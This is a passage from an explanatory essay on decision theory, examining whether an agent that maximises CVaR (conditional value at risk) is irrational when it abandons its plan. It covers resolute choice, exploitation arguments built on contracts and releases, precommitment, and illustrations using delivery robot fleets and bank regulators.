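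It is less clear that the CVaR agent has consumed anything. Benjamin's chance mattered because it made the procedure fair, and it remains true afterward that he had it. In the main example, the agent had a 90% chance of 2 but did not get the 2. If it cares only about returns, that lost chance is worth nothing to it in the bad branch. Machina's argument works for an agent that cares about the risks it runs as well as what it receives. Such an agent could count a 0 after a good chance of 2 as a different outcome from a plain 0. Hammond's framework allows this, since anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, redescribing the outcomes could excuse a violation of almost any theory of rational choice.

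The philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping the plan in a different way. Under *resolute choice*, the agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. The usual objection is that a resolute agent acts against its own preferences, which "would seem to defy the very notion of preference", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the agent values keeping its commitments, its preferences should already include that value. In the main example, keeping the commitment would have to be worth more than 2 to outweigh the attraction of the safe option.

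This objection doesn't apply to an agent that carries its threshold forward, because even inside the branch it still prefers to gamble by its own measure. But Rudloff and colleagues object that following the first-stage equations later on may mean pursuing an objective that makes no economic sense at that point. The agent can answer this well only if the threshold is also a target it had anyway, such as the size of a debt.

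### Paying for a commitment and then for a release

These arguments rest on intuitions about what should count. The exploitation argument is meant to avoid relying on such intuitions by showing that the agent can lose money for certain.

At the start, an agent that expects to play safe in the bad branch would pay up to 0.7 for a contract that forces it to gamble there. Once it reaches the branch, it would pay up to 2 to get out of the contract. Suppose a trader charges 0.5 for the contract and 1 for the release. With the contract in force, the agent's static CVaR would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is better than 0, so it signs. In the bad branch, gambling has a conditional CVaR of −2.5, while paying for the release and playing safe gives −1.5, so it buys the release.

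| What the agent buys | Return in the good branch | Return in the bad branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it plays safe | 2 | 0 |
| The contract only | 1.5 | 0.5 or −2.5 |
| The contract and then the release | 1.5 | −1.5 |

An agent that makes both payments does worse in every outcome than if it had made neither, so no attitude to risk could justify making both. It loses 0.5 in the good branch and 1.5 in the bad one, where it takes the safe option whether or not it made the payments. If the prices were close to the most it would pay, it would lose almost 0.7 in the good branch and almost 2.7 in the bad one.

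But few agents would fall for the trader's scheme. A naive agent sees no need to sign the contract. A foresighted agent doesn't sign either if it knows that the release will be for sale at 1. It foresees that it would buy the release, so the contract would cost it 0.5 and change nothing. An agent that keeps its plan doesn't need the contract and wouldn't want a release once in the branch. The scheme works only on an agent that foresees that it would play safe without a contract but doesn't foresee that it would pay to escape from one. That agent mispredicts its own behavior, and an agent can re-evaluate its plan without making that mistake.

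The naive agent can be exploited more simply, with a single payment. Suppose the bad branch offers only the safe option, and the trader charges 0.5 at the start for the right to gamble there. The naive agent buys this right because it expects the right to raise its static CVaR from 0 to 0.2. In the bad branch it plays safe anyway, so it ends with 1.5 or −0.5 instead of 2 or 0. An agent that foresaw this choice would also avoid this loss.

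A foresighted agent will still pay for a contract that it can't escape. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) builds a subtler argument on this fact, using an agent with Allais's preferences, but the reasoning also applies to the main example. After paying 0.5 for an unbreakable contract, the foresighted agent gets 1.5, 0.5 or −2.5. An agent that gambled without a contract would get 2, 1 or −2 in the same circumstances, so the foresighted agent pays 0.5 to do something it could have done for free.

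The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replies that such an agent couldn't have gambled without paying for the contract, because it would have played safe instead. Compared with playing safe, the contract doesn't give it a sure loss, since it ends up with 0.5 instead of 0 whenever the gamble wins. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* finds this reply unsatisfying because nothing outside the agent prevents it from gambling without the contract. That option is unavailable only because the agent insists on following its preference of the moment, and that policy still needs a defense.

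Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island, and most people think this precaution is wise. The song changes which outcome he wants, whereas the CVaR agent prefers 1 to 0 and 0 to −2 at both moments. To follow its plan, the agent would only have to accept a risk that it had already judged worth taking, so giving something up to bind itself in advance is harder to justify.

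The foresighted agent would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid learning which branch it is in until after it chooses. Without that information it would gamble, and its static CVaR would be 0.7 instead of 0. Agents that violate expected utility often behave like this. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends giving something up to avoid free evidence by separating what is good for an agent's beliefs from what is good for its goals. Her defense is plausible for a foresighted agent that can't hold itself to a plan, but an agent that can isn't harmed by learning its branch before choosing.

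### What the agent is after

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* traces these disagreements to an unstated assumption about the agent's goals. Suppose the agent's goal at each moment is to face the best risk then available. In the bad branch, it ranks the safe option highest, so taking that option is no mistake, whatever the agent wanted earlier. If its goal is instead to have faced the best risk from the beginning, it should gamble. Neither goal supports both of Hammond's premises, so an agent with either goal has no reason to accept expected utility theory because of his theorem.

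Another possibility is that the agent cares only about returns, and its attitude to risk is one of several ways to pursue them. The paper gives the example of the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 of them for a coin toss that could win him 100. Either choice seems reasonable. Likewise, if the CVaR agent cares only about returns, it may gamble or play safe in the bad branch without being irrational, because each option sometimes does better than the other. Changing the plan would then not be a mistake in itself, but paying 0.5 for a contract would be, since the agent could have gambled without it and been richer in every outcome.

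This seems the most convincing view of the main example, but it treats the ranking by CVaR as optional both before and after the first outcome, which is a drawback for anyone who takes CVaR seriously. If the ranking is optional, the planning loss of 0.7 isn't by itself evidence of irrationality.

### Blaming CVaR instead

A critic can go further and blame the objective itself. If a person wants a high average over the worst tenth of outcomes, news about which branch has occurred changes which outcomes that desire is about. The news has no such effect on a desire to be rich or to be able to repay a debt of 1. Rudloff and colleagues also object that a static plan can make a supposedly cautious agent neutral to risk in some situations, as it does in the bad branch, and they recommend a nested objective instead. Someone who finds both of Hammond's premises compelling will also reject static CVaR,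 but would have to reject nested CVaR as well, since its value depends on the shape of the tree.

The best reply is that CVaR can be a good way for an outsider to judge a whole policy once, but was never meant to describe what an agent wants from moment to moment. A designer might send out 1,000 delivery robots, each of which goes through the main example independently. About 900 end at 2. The designer cares about the worst-performing tenth of the fleet, which is the 100 or so robots that reach the bad branch. If they gamble, they average about 0.7, and if they play safe, they average 0. For this designer, the good branch actually happened, to the other 900 or so robots. A robot that re-evaluated in the bad branch would be applying the designer's standard to the robots in that branch instead of the whole fleet.

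The reply depends on the robots' outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that a single storm decides the branch for the whole fleet, while the gambles remain independent of each other. In a storm, all 1,000 robots are in the bad branch, and if they gamble, about 100 of them end at −2. The worst tenth of the fleet that day then averages about −2, which is the value the re-evaluating agent computes. A designer who has to answer for each day's results would want these robots to play safe. If there is only one robot and it makes only one trip, the 1,000 runs are hypothetical, and the designer faces the original dispute again.

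The reply applies less well to regulators than to designers, because regulators usually test more than once. Suppose a regulator accepts any position with a CVaR of at least 0. A bank that plans to gamble passes at the start, with a CVaR of 0.7. If the bank then reaches the bad branch and the regulator repeats the test at the same level, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, and the bank has to add 2 in capital or play safe. The regulator has then rejected a plan it had accepted, even though the bank may have been willing to keep it.
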